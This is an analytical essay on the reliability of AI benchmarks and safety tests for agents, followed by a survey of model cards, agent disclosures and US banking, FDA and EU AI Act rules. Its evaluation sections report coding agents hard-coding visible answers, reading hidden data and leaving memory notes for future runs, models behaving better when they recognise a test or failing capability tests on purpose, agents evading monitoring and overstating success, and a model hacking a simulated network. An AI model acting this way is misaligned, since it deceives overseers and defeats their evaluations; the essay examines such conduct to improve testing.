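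*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) concludes that benchmarks reliably rank models, but that the scores themselves rarely carry over from one dataset to another. In one experiment, researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images made to differ from ImageNet, and the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

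A ranking is much less useful for safety. It can help a hospital choose the more careful of two agents, but the hospital also needs to know whether that agent leaks patient data in one run in ten or one in ten thousand.

Hardt thinks that even the rankings have become less reliable with language models. Developers train on text from the internet, so a weaker model may rank higher merely because it saw more material resembling the test. To correct for this, he suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task before comparing them. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model to the comparison can also change the order of the strongest ones. Human graders struggle to judge models that know more than they do. Using another model as the judge saves at most half of the human grading if the model under test is at least as good as the judge.

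### What a safety test borrows

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a score estimates a model's expected error. The test data must be independent of the model and satisfy the i.i.d. assumption, and there must be enough of it. Safety tests of agents need these conditions too, and also depend on facts about the model that researchers could take for granted with a classifier.

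| What the test assumes | The X-ray classifier | An agent |
|---|---|---|
| The questions are new to the model | Researchers set aside a fifth of the patients | The answers may be in its training text, or online during the test |
| Test cases resemble real use | True at two hospital systems, false at the third | A simulated company may have no security staff and no real money |
| The model acts the same in a test as elsewhere | Training gave it no reason to distinguish the two | It may recognize the test and behave better |
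| The system is finished | Its parameters were fixed | Its memory, tools and instructions can change afterwards |

Adding more test cases reduces only the random error in the score, so it doesn't help when one of these assumptions fails.

### Leaked questions and faulty checks

SWE-bench Verified was once a leading test of coding ability. In each task, an agent receives a real problem report from an open-source project and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on it, OpenAI judged in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

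Leaked solutions raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so each flaw can partly hide the other. Suppose the tests for 10% of the tasks reject every solution except the one the project originally adopted. A perfect programmer who had never seen the tasks would score about 90%, while a model that had memorized the original solutions could score 100%. Gains above about 90% would therefore be evidence of a leak rather than greater skill.

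Removing test questions from the training data would not fully solve this, because agents can look up known solutions during the test, as Cursor found. Developers therefore increasingly keep some questions private.

### Coding agents with a visible score

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) show in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* how much a private set can help. They asked two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to write a program for an app that checks people's memory of the Quran. The program had to identify the recited verses from a flawed automatic transcript and divide the text between them. Each agent worked unattended for up to an hour or 30 experiments, keeping a change only if it improved the score. The score added up three kinds of error, so lower was better, and a program that did nothing scored 2.

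The first study scored the agents on 258 recordings whose answers they could partly see, because each error report printed the expected verses. Codex did about ten times better than Claude, but each of its three programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's programs contained none. One of Codex's programs also matched a particular garbled transcript directly to its answer.

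For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues hid 107 of the recordings, told both agents they had done so, removed the answers from the error reports, and isolated the runs from each other. After these changes, the hard-coded verse numbers disappeared.

| Average score over three runs (lower is better) | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
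| Second study, hidden recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| The same, counting only recitations | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The last two rows give opposite rankings because of a single mistake. Only two of the hidden recordings were not recitations, and one of Codex's programs wrongly accepted one of them, which added 0.5 to its score. On the 105 real recitations, Codex's programs did better than Claude's. The hidden set exposed a misleading lead, but its overall score was also misleading without this breakdown. The overall score also made the best program's advantage over the app's existing software look larger, at about tenfold compared with about threefold on recitations alone.

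The paper concludes that memorization vanished with one paragraph of disclosure. The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers made four changes at once, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Withholding the answers alone might have been enough. The results are also weak evidence of how Claude and Codex behave in general, since each agent had only three runs on one task.

The agents also found information they weren't meant to have. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read earlier logs and another agent's unfinished solution. Claude twice left notes in its long-term memory for "future runs". The researchers discarded the affected results and gave each later run a fresh copy of the project without the hidden recordings. Holding data out of a classifier's training is enough to keep it unseen, but an agent can search for it, so developers also have to keep it off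 the machine.

A hidden set worked here because memorized answers, unlike the trick of rewriting the tests, are useless on new cases.

### When private questions measure something else

In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market and found that private questions can also make a benchmark less informative. In the simulation, six AI companies compete on 13 benchmarks, and customers choose between them partly by their scores. For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matches best. Making all the benchmarks private shrank the gap on ten of them and widened it on three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

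A score in the simulation is a weighted sum of a model's abilities. If c lists those abilities, making a benchmark private changes the score by

c · (w_private − w_public)

where the two w's are the weights that the private and public questions give to each ability. Suppose a model rates 0.4 for knowledge and 0.6 for reasoning. A public medical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning gives it 0.47. A private version that weights them equally gives it 0.50, although the model hasn't improved and its users are no better off.

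Most of the result follows from the assumption that private questions weight abilities differently. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same, no benchmark's gap changed consistently in either direction. The simulation therefore isn't evidence that secrecy does harm in itself. It also uses the weights to stand in for memorized questions, so it can't be used to estimate how much cheating a private test prevents. Dave and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses. When they counted only the customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results changed direction.

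Developers who replace leaked safety questions can check the new set by testing an older model that can't have seen either set. The model should do about equally well on both. If it doesn't, the new questions probably measure something different, and developers shouldn't treat a change in score as a change in safety.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Keeping a question private doesn't help if the model can tell it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, cheated on peralice's tempting task in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt called the task a benchmark.

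Let a be the share of test cases that a model recognizes. If it misbehaves at rate m₁ when it recognizes a test and at rate m₂ when it doesn't, the test measures

a · m₁ + (1 − a) · m₂

With m₁ = 7%, m₂ = 34% and half of the cases recognized, the measured rate is 20.5%. A developer who knew a could correct for this. But a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down, so counting the times it mentions being tested gives only a lower limit on a. Even the 34% may be too low, because Fable 5.2 could have recognized some of the tests without being told.

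Developers acknowledge that models may recognize when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may do so more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) discusses this awareness and whether results from fixed tests carry over to real use.

When a model can recognize that it is being tested, tests of ability are less compromised than tests of behavior. The model can hide a bad habit during a test, but it can't fake breaking into a well-defended network. It could fail on purpose, though, so a low score on an ability test is weaker evidence than a high one.

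### Simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of this kind. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, had been through a security review, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. Nobody had written a solution in advance, so a leaked answer was less of a concern than in an ordinary benchmark.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network without human help in all 12 of its runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the runs were independent, its true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. All 12 runs attacked the same network, so this estimate doesn't apply to others.

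The conditions also differed from real use. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, and no security team was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models a head start, which shows that realistic environments contain mistakes, much as labels did. The result is strong evidence of an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol lacked, but it doesn't show how often a customer could use the public version to break into a real company.

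Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". A model now succeeds every time, so the success rate can't measure further improvement, and evaluators will need a harder network.

In another of the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked the open-source software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026). It created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated projects. This percentage depends heavily on the situations the testers chose, so, as with image benchmarks, it is safer to use it to compare models in the same simulation than to predict how often such attacks will happen elsewhere.

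### Measuring agents while people use them

Evaluators can avoid artificial cases by examining ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Transluce study of 8,600 real coding sessions. Around 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and around 2% contained severe cases of agents overstating their success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

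At that rate, each behavior appeared in about 170 sessions, enough to measure its frequency to within about 0.3 percentage points if the reviewers classified every session correctly. Rarer harms are harder to measure this way. If an agent did something disastrous in one session out of 100,000, a sample of this size would have only an 8% chance of containing at least one example. This method also measures harm only after some of it has happened.

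Companies can find some problems earlier by watching how agents behave when their own employees use them. OpenAI monitors models during training and internal use, and runs simulated deployments and adversarial audits. Anthropic reviews models before its staff use them, then monitors that use, partly with software that can block actions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

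Continuous monitoring suits a system that keeps changing in use. An agent's memory can make it unsafe weeks after it passes a test, and a monitor that is still running might detect this. But AI researchers use agents differently from bank or hospital staff, so a good record inside a laboratory is only partial evidence about use elsewhere. The strength of that evidence also depends on how much the monitor misses.

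### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside review written for METR and published on October 20, 2026, gives a good idea of how far these methods can be trusted. It assessed the argument in Anthropic's August report that misalignment in its models, including Claude Mythos 5, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic reasoned that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many settings was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from other kinds of misalignment.

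Their best guess was that the risk had been low as of July, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

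The doubt about detection matters even when a model passes every test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is severely misaligned. If a safe model would pass the tests 99% of the time and a misaligned one 90% of the time, passing lowers that chance only to 4.6%. If a misaligned model would pass just 10% of the time, passing lowers it to about 0.5%. These pass rates are hard to estimate because nobody has a set of severely misaligned models to test. Researchers can train such models deliberately, but naturally occurring misalignment might be harder to detect.

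A safety argument based on a model's limited capability also holds only until a more capable model arrives. Until then, it assumes that the model did not fail capability tests on purpose. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that a model may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

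METR had much more access for its next assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's reading of evidence they can't see, whereas anyone with the TIMIT disc could rerun a speech-recognition test.

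## Documents and regulations written for a model that does not change

Few people who depend on an AI system can test it themselves, so a hospital or a bank relies mostly on what the developer publishes and what regulators require. Developers and regulators designed these documents and rules for models that stayed the same after release. A description or an approval therefore still applied until someone deliberately changed the model.

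### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document with every trained model, as a counterpart to the datasheet for a dataset. A model card gives the model's version and date, its intended uses, and its training and test data. It also breaks down the test results by group of people or by condition. One of the original example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists the program's errors by age and gender. A card for the pneumonia classifier could have listed results by hospital, which would have warned buyers not to rely on the combined score.

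Each model card describes one version of a model, so developers have to write a new one after retraining. That is little work for a classifier that changes once a year. Chatbots needed a longer document because their behavior also depends on filters, standing instructions and other software around the model. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023 and called it a system card. System cards can run to more than a hundred pages, but they describe the product at release and can't cover the notes an agent will write later or the tools a customer will connect to it.

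Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues designed the reward report (2023) for systems that change. Developers state what a reinforcement learning system optimizes and what effects they expect, then revise the report as they watch the system in use. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) list reward reports among twelve ways to document AI systems. They found no documentation for agents comparable to the cards in that index and its predecessor.

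### What developers publish about agents

The index covers 30 widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. Researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent from public documents. Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of their 240 entries were empty. That was 59% of all the empty entries in the index, although these fields made up only 18% of it.

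| What the researchers found in public documents | Agents |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 of 30 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 of 30 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| Results on a capability benchmark | 9 of 30 |
| A way for users to pause or stop the agent | 20 of 30 |

More autonomous agents did not reliably come with more safety evidence. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, but developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The number of agent-specific system cards is also uncertain, because elsewhere in their paper Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have one.

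Most of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and the model's developer has usually published a system card for it. That card is a poor substitute for one about the agent, because models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when researchers gave them tools. A buyer who read only about the chat model could expect the agent to refuse more often than it does. Perplexity's Comet, a browser that works through a task without asking for approval, had no published safety evaluation of its own. In 2025, security researchers found several ways to attack it with planted instructions.

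The index measures what companies disclosed, so a company that tested its agent thoroughly but published nothing looks the same as one that never tested. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments, and they recorded "none found" separately from a confirmed absence. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies sent substantive comments, so some published material may be missing. A company also gets credit for disclosing a test regardless of the test's quality. The index therefore can't show that the 25 agents without published results were less safe than the other five, but it does show that outsiders had little evidence for judging whether they were.

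### Three sets of rules

Regulators can demand evidence that developers don't publish. Those in American banking, American medical devices and the European Union began with similar assumptions about models but have responded differently to generative AI and agents.

| | US banking | US medical devices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | A model produces an estimate, and people decide what to do with it | The manufacturer chooses each change and can test it before release | The provider can describe the system, and any later changes, before selling it |
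| Recent change | Guidance from April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI; one agency has since given its examiners a separate framework | Manufacturers can get planned changes approved in advance; the regulator has asked for views on generative AI | The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems |
| Main gap | Specific expectations for banks that use agents | Guidance on agents and on models that another company updates | Finished standards, and a way to judge gradual change |

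### Banks

Banks have long used statistical models to score loan applicants and detect fraud. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 on the risk that a model is wrong or misused. The agencies defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. They asked banks to check each model's design, compare its estimates with what later happened, monitor it in use, and review it at least once a year.

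In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this text. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three kinds of check but lets each bank decide how often and how thoroughly to apply them. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The agencies' new guidance for banks keeps some of the old assumptions. It attributes losses to "decisions made based on model output", which implies that someone other than the model makes the decisions. Validation generally happens before first use, and the suggested tests include held-out data. The agencies accounted for changing data, since they also want banks to watch for changes in clients, products and markets, but they did not account for a model that takes actions.

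These checks suit a model that estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, because after a few months the bank knows which payments were fraudulent and can check the estimates against them. An agent that makes payments gives no such estimate, so the bank would have to examine what the agent did and whether it was authorized to do it.

In a footnote, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They did not adapt the checks for agents. The 2011 version, written long before such systems existed, did not mention or exclude them.

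Banks that use agents still have duties. The same footnote tells them to rely on their own risk management to choose controls for tools that the guidance doesn't cover. Supervisors won't criticize a bank for ignoring the guidance, but they still can for breaking the law or operating unsafely. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) makes the same point to bankers. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

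In the OCC bulletin that announced the guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies also promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only planned on July 9, when the consulting firm CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

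On November 4, the OCC filled part of the gap on its own with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. The title is misleading because the agency now uses "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order, for what it used to call artificial intelligence.

Under this framework, examiners can judge a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it, and how closely people oversee it, and give less weight to its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. This approach is sensible now that a system's outputs can take effect without a person acting on them.

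Other parts of the framework deal with changing state and with data that nobody selected. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, summarizes the main suggestions in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may reassess a system after any material change, control the data it creates through its prompts, outputs and logs, and monitor both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. It may also adjust its checks for models that give different answers to the same question or that a supplier keeps updating.

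Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC created no enforceable standards and does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. If a bank gave poor answers about an agent's permissions, an examiner could have no specific rule to apply. The bank would still have a general duty to operate safely, but that duty gives it little idea in advance of how much testing is enough.

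State regulators have taken similar steps. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, so their examiners may reach many small banks that were not the main audience for the federal guidance. That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to go further. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance.

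### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to deal with changing models earlier, because manufacturers wanted to retrain medical software on new data. In a 2019 discussion paper, it called an algorithm "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and doesn't change with use. The retinal software is locked in this sense. But if every important change needs a new review, a manufacturer may keep selling an older model when it has a better one.

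The FDA's solution was the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency last updated its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

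Suppose the maker of the retinal software wants to support a new camera. Its plan might allow retraining on photographs from that camera, provided that the new version detects at least 85% of disease cases in a separate set of patients. If it detects fewer, the manufacturer has to keep the old version. Allowing only changes that the manufacturer has chosen and tested preserves most of the protection of a locked model while removing much of the delay.

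The plan is harder to apply to a device built on a language model. Such a model's answers to the same input vary, so it isn't locked in the FDA's sense even if nobody changes its parameters. The manufacturer may also rent the model from another company, which can update it on its own schedule. And if the device is an agent with a memory, it can change whenever someone uses it.

The number of changes matters too. Suppose an acceptance test mistakenly passes one harmful change in 20. A manufacturer that tests three harmful updates has a 14% chance of releasing at least one of them. If an agent writes 100 harmful notes in a year and each is tested, about five will pass. A plan for an agent would therefore need both tests of each change and limits on what the agent may do, regardless of what its notes contain.

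On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that addresses some of these problems. According to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an account by the law firm Covington, the FDA proposes to rate each software function on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Like the OCC, the FDA would look more closely at systems that act.

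The FDA also asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates to a model they don't control, perhaps through contracts or technical safeguards. Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and manufacturers could refer to it with permission. But manufacturers would still have to evaluate the finished device, which avoids the mistake of treating a model's documents as evidence about everything built on it.

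The FDA acknowledges that planning and tool use by agents may bring new risks and asks whether they need further evaluation, but it doesn't propose separate rules for agents. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if manufacturers monitored their devices closely afterwards. That would suit a device that keeps changing, but patients would bear some of the risk that testing before approval was meant to catch.

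None of this is binding, or even draft guidance. The FDA took comments until October 19, and the law firm Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. Covington also lists questions the paper leaves open, including how much evidence each level of risk would require and when a generative AI function counts as a medical device.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and the law entered into force in August 2024. Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements.

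The EU AI Act allows for models that change, defining an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". Article 15 also requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Perdomo and colleagues studied a similar problem. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its level of risk stays fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility is clearly divided among the people involved.

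Article 10 of the EU AI Act shows the influence of supervised learning most clearly. It requires the datasets that developers use for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, object that these rules assume a finite dataset that exists before the system goes into use, whereas an agent keeps collecting information. They are mainly concerned with privacy, but the same problem applies to data quality.

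When an agent turns what it reads at work into notes and uses them in later tasks, the notes have some of the effects of training data, although they never change a parameter. Article 10 could be defended on the grounds that such material is input, not training data, and that no law could require a provider to inspect it beforehand. That defense is weaker for this kind of agent than for a classifier, where it is a good one because each input affects only one result.

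Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. Stopping a program that only ranks applicants is easy and does no damage. If an agent has already sent 300 rejection emails, stopping it prevents further emails but doesn't recall the ones it sent. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the rules to give more attention to automatic logging and the detection of unusual behavior.

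Many products may not have a stop button. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents they studied, although these four could work autonomously. Some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once. A company may hesitate to stop a misbehaving agent if doing so shuts down all its automated work, which makes this a poor form of oversight.

### When a changed agent becomes a new system

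A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the modified system is legally a new system. Changes that the provider planned and documented don't count as substantial modifications. The rule therefore resembles the FDA's change plans, and it works well when changes come as separate updates.

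Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, apply the definition to three ways in which an agent's behavior can change:

- Choosing among documented tools or learning within a session is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.
- Further training on data from use may be one, unless the original assessment covered it.
- Gradual drift is the hardest case. An agent may build up memories that alter its behavior, or combine its tools in ways that nobody expected.

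Drift is difficult to deal with because an agent's behavior can change without an update or any change to its parameters. For example, the provider of a hypothetical recruitment agent has documented that it can save notes about a manager's preferences. After a manager turns down several applicants with career gaps, the agent saves a note to prefer continuous employment. From then on it ranks parents returning to work lower, which may be discrimination.

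Whether this is a substantial modification depends on what the provider had to foresee, which the Act doesn't settle. If describing the memory feature is enough, a provider could excuse almost any drift by mentioning memory in general terms. If the provider had to foresee the effect of each note, it would need to examine far more changes than any assessment could cover.

The EU's general guide to product rules has a different test for software. A change makes a new product if it alters the product's functions or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate, if it changes the hazard or raises the risk, and if someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. The recruitment agent arguably meets the first two conditions, but it has stayed in the same office, so nobody has supplied it again. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch, between rules that depend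 on single events and systems that change continuously, the deepest tension in the current rules. The AI Act's definition fits better because it doesn't require a new release.

They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that can't tell whether its agent still behaves as it did when assessed can't show that the agent remains accurate, robust and under human oversight. The European Commission seems less concerned. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* states that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents and that the existing rules apply to them.

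These positions are compatible because the Commission addresses whether the Act covers agents, while Nannini and colleagues address whether a provider could comply with it. If both are right, the Act covers some agents that nobody could lawfully sell once the duties apply. The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

The conclusion about compliance depends heavily on the word "untraceable". Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers save regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies, compare its behavior with that in the original assessment, and reassess the agent when the difference exceeds a set limit. For example, suppose the recruitment agent originally recommended 30% of returning parents for interview, and the note lowers this to 24%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, the provider would need about 340 such applicants for an 80% chance of detecting the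 drop, which would take almost seven years for an employer with 50 a year.

With a snapshot, the provider can right away run a few hundred stored applications through the agent with and without the new note and compare the recommendations. This makes the drift traceable only if the test cases include returning parents, and an effect on some other group could remain hidden. So the argument rules out only those high-risk agents with memory whose providers can't reconstruct and test what changed.

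Nannini and colleagues also describe the bar as current law, but the high-risk duties did not yet apply when they published the paper in April 2026, and the EU has since postponed them. The start date for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Until those dates, a provider can sell a high-risk agent in the EU without passing this assessment, though other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply.

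Many agents will remain outside the high-risk rules even after 2028. An agent that answers customers' questions and issues refunds isn't high-risk merely because it handles money. Since August 2026 it has generally had to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and EU cybersecurity law will require protection against attackers. But Nannini and colleagues find that no general rule requires providers to show before sale that such an agent won't harm people through its normal operation.

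Some European authorities have responded faster within their own fields. In February 2026, Spain's data protection agency published 71 pages of guidance on agents, which Nannini and colleagues call the first from an EU supervisory authority to focus on how agents work and not just on their outputs. The agency says a company remains responsible for the personal data its agent handles, however autonomously the agent acts. It didn't need a new law to say this because data protection rules already assign responsibility to whoever decides how to use the data.

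### Why adaptation has been slow

Regulators mostly attribute their caution to the speed of change. The American banking agencies gave this as their reason for excluding agents, and the Commission gives a similar reason for keeping its views preliminary. But this explains only part of the delay, because an agency can publish provisional advice even when technology is moving too fast for detailed, permanent rules. Less than seven months after the exclusion, for example, the OCC published a framework with sixteen components, which it called a living document that it expects to revise.

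Regulators were also slow when the technology was simpler. The FDA took more than five years to follow its 2019 discussion paper with final guidance on change plans, and those plans were mainly for models that learn from labeled data. In the meantime it approved individual plans, the first in 2020. Some of the delay over agents is therefore probably the time a regulator usually takes to turn practice into policy.

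The lack of agreed tests is the explanation with the best independent support. The EU's technical standards, meant to tell providers how to meet the high-risk requirements, were still unfinished in May 2026. When the Commission first proposed the postponement in November 2025, it tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Nannini and colleagues add that researchers have almost no validated ways to evaluate agents, particularly several agents working together, so standards writers have little to build on. The FDA's questions about how to test generative AI also fit this explanation.

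The lack of standards does not justify every omission. Cartagena and Teixeira used fixed rules to count forbidden tool calls, and a developer could already publish similar results. Those results would not establish whether an agent is safe, but a buyer would learn more from them than from an empty field in the index. Regulators could also ask for records of an agent's permissions, memory and actions before anyone agrees on a passing score.

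There is little evidence on the role of cost. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governing agents takes expertise and investment that governments struggle to provide. This is plausible, but the effect of such shortages is hard to separate from other causes. Among developers, the large AI companies published the most about safety, as one would expect if testing is expensive. But business platforms, a group that includes products from IBM and Salesforce, had the highest share of missing safety information, at 66%. Companies of that size could afford to test their agents, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason there. They may see little benefit in publishing results that could put off customers.

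Industry pressure is possible but hard to demonstrate. The OCC lists industry feedback among the reasons for the April guidance, along with its own experience and advances in modeling. This shows that the agencies listened to banks about model rules in general, but not that banks asked them to leave out agents. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies' involvement in writing EU standards could weaken the rules for agents, but their warning is about incentives and isn't evidence that this has happened.

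Political direction may matter as much as lobbying. In its November framework, the OCC cites the executive order and says it supports reasonable adoption of AI, which could make its officials reluctant to add requirements even if no bank objected. To separate these influences, researchers would need a record of what companies asked for and what regulators then changed. The FDA may provide one, because comments on its discussion papers are generally public and researchers will be able to compare them with the guidance that eventually follows.
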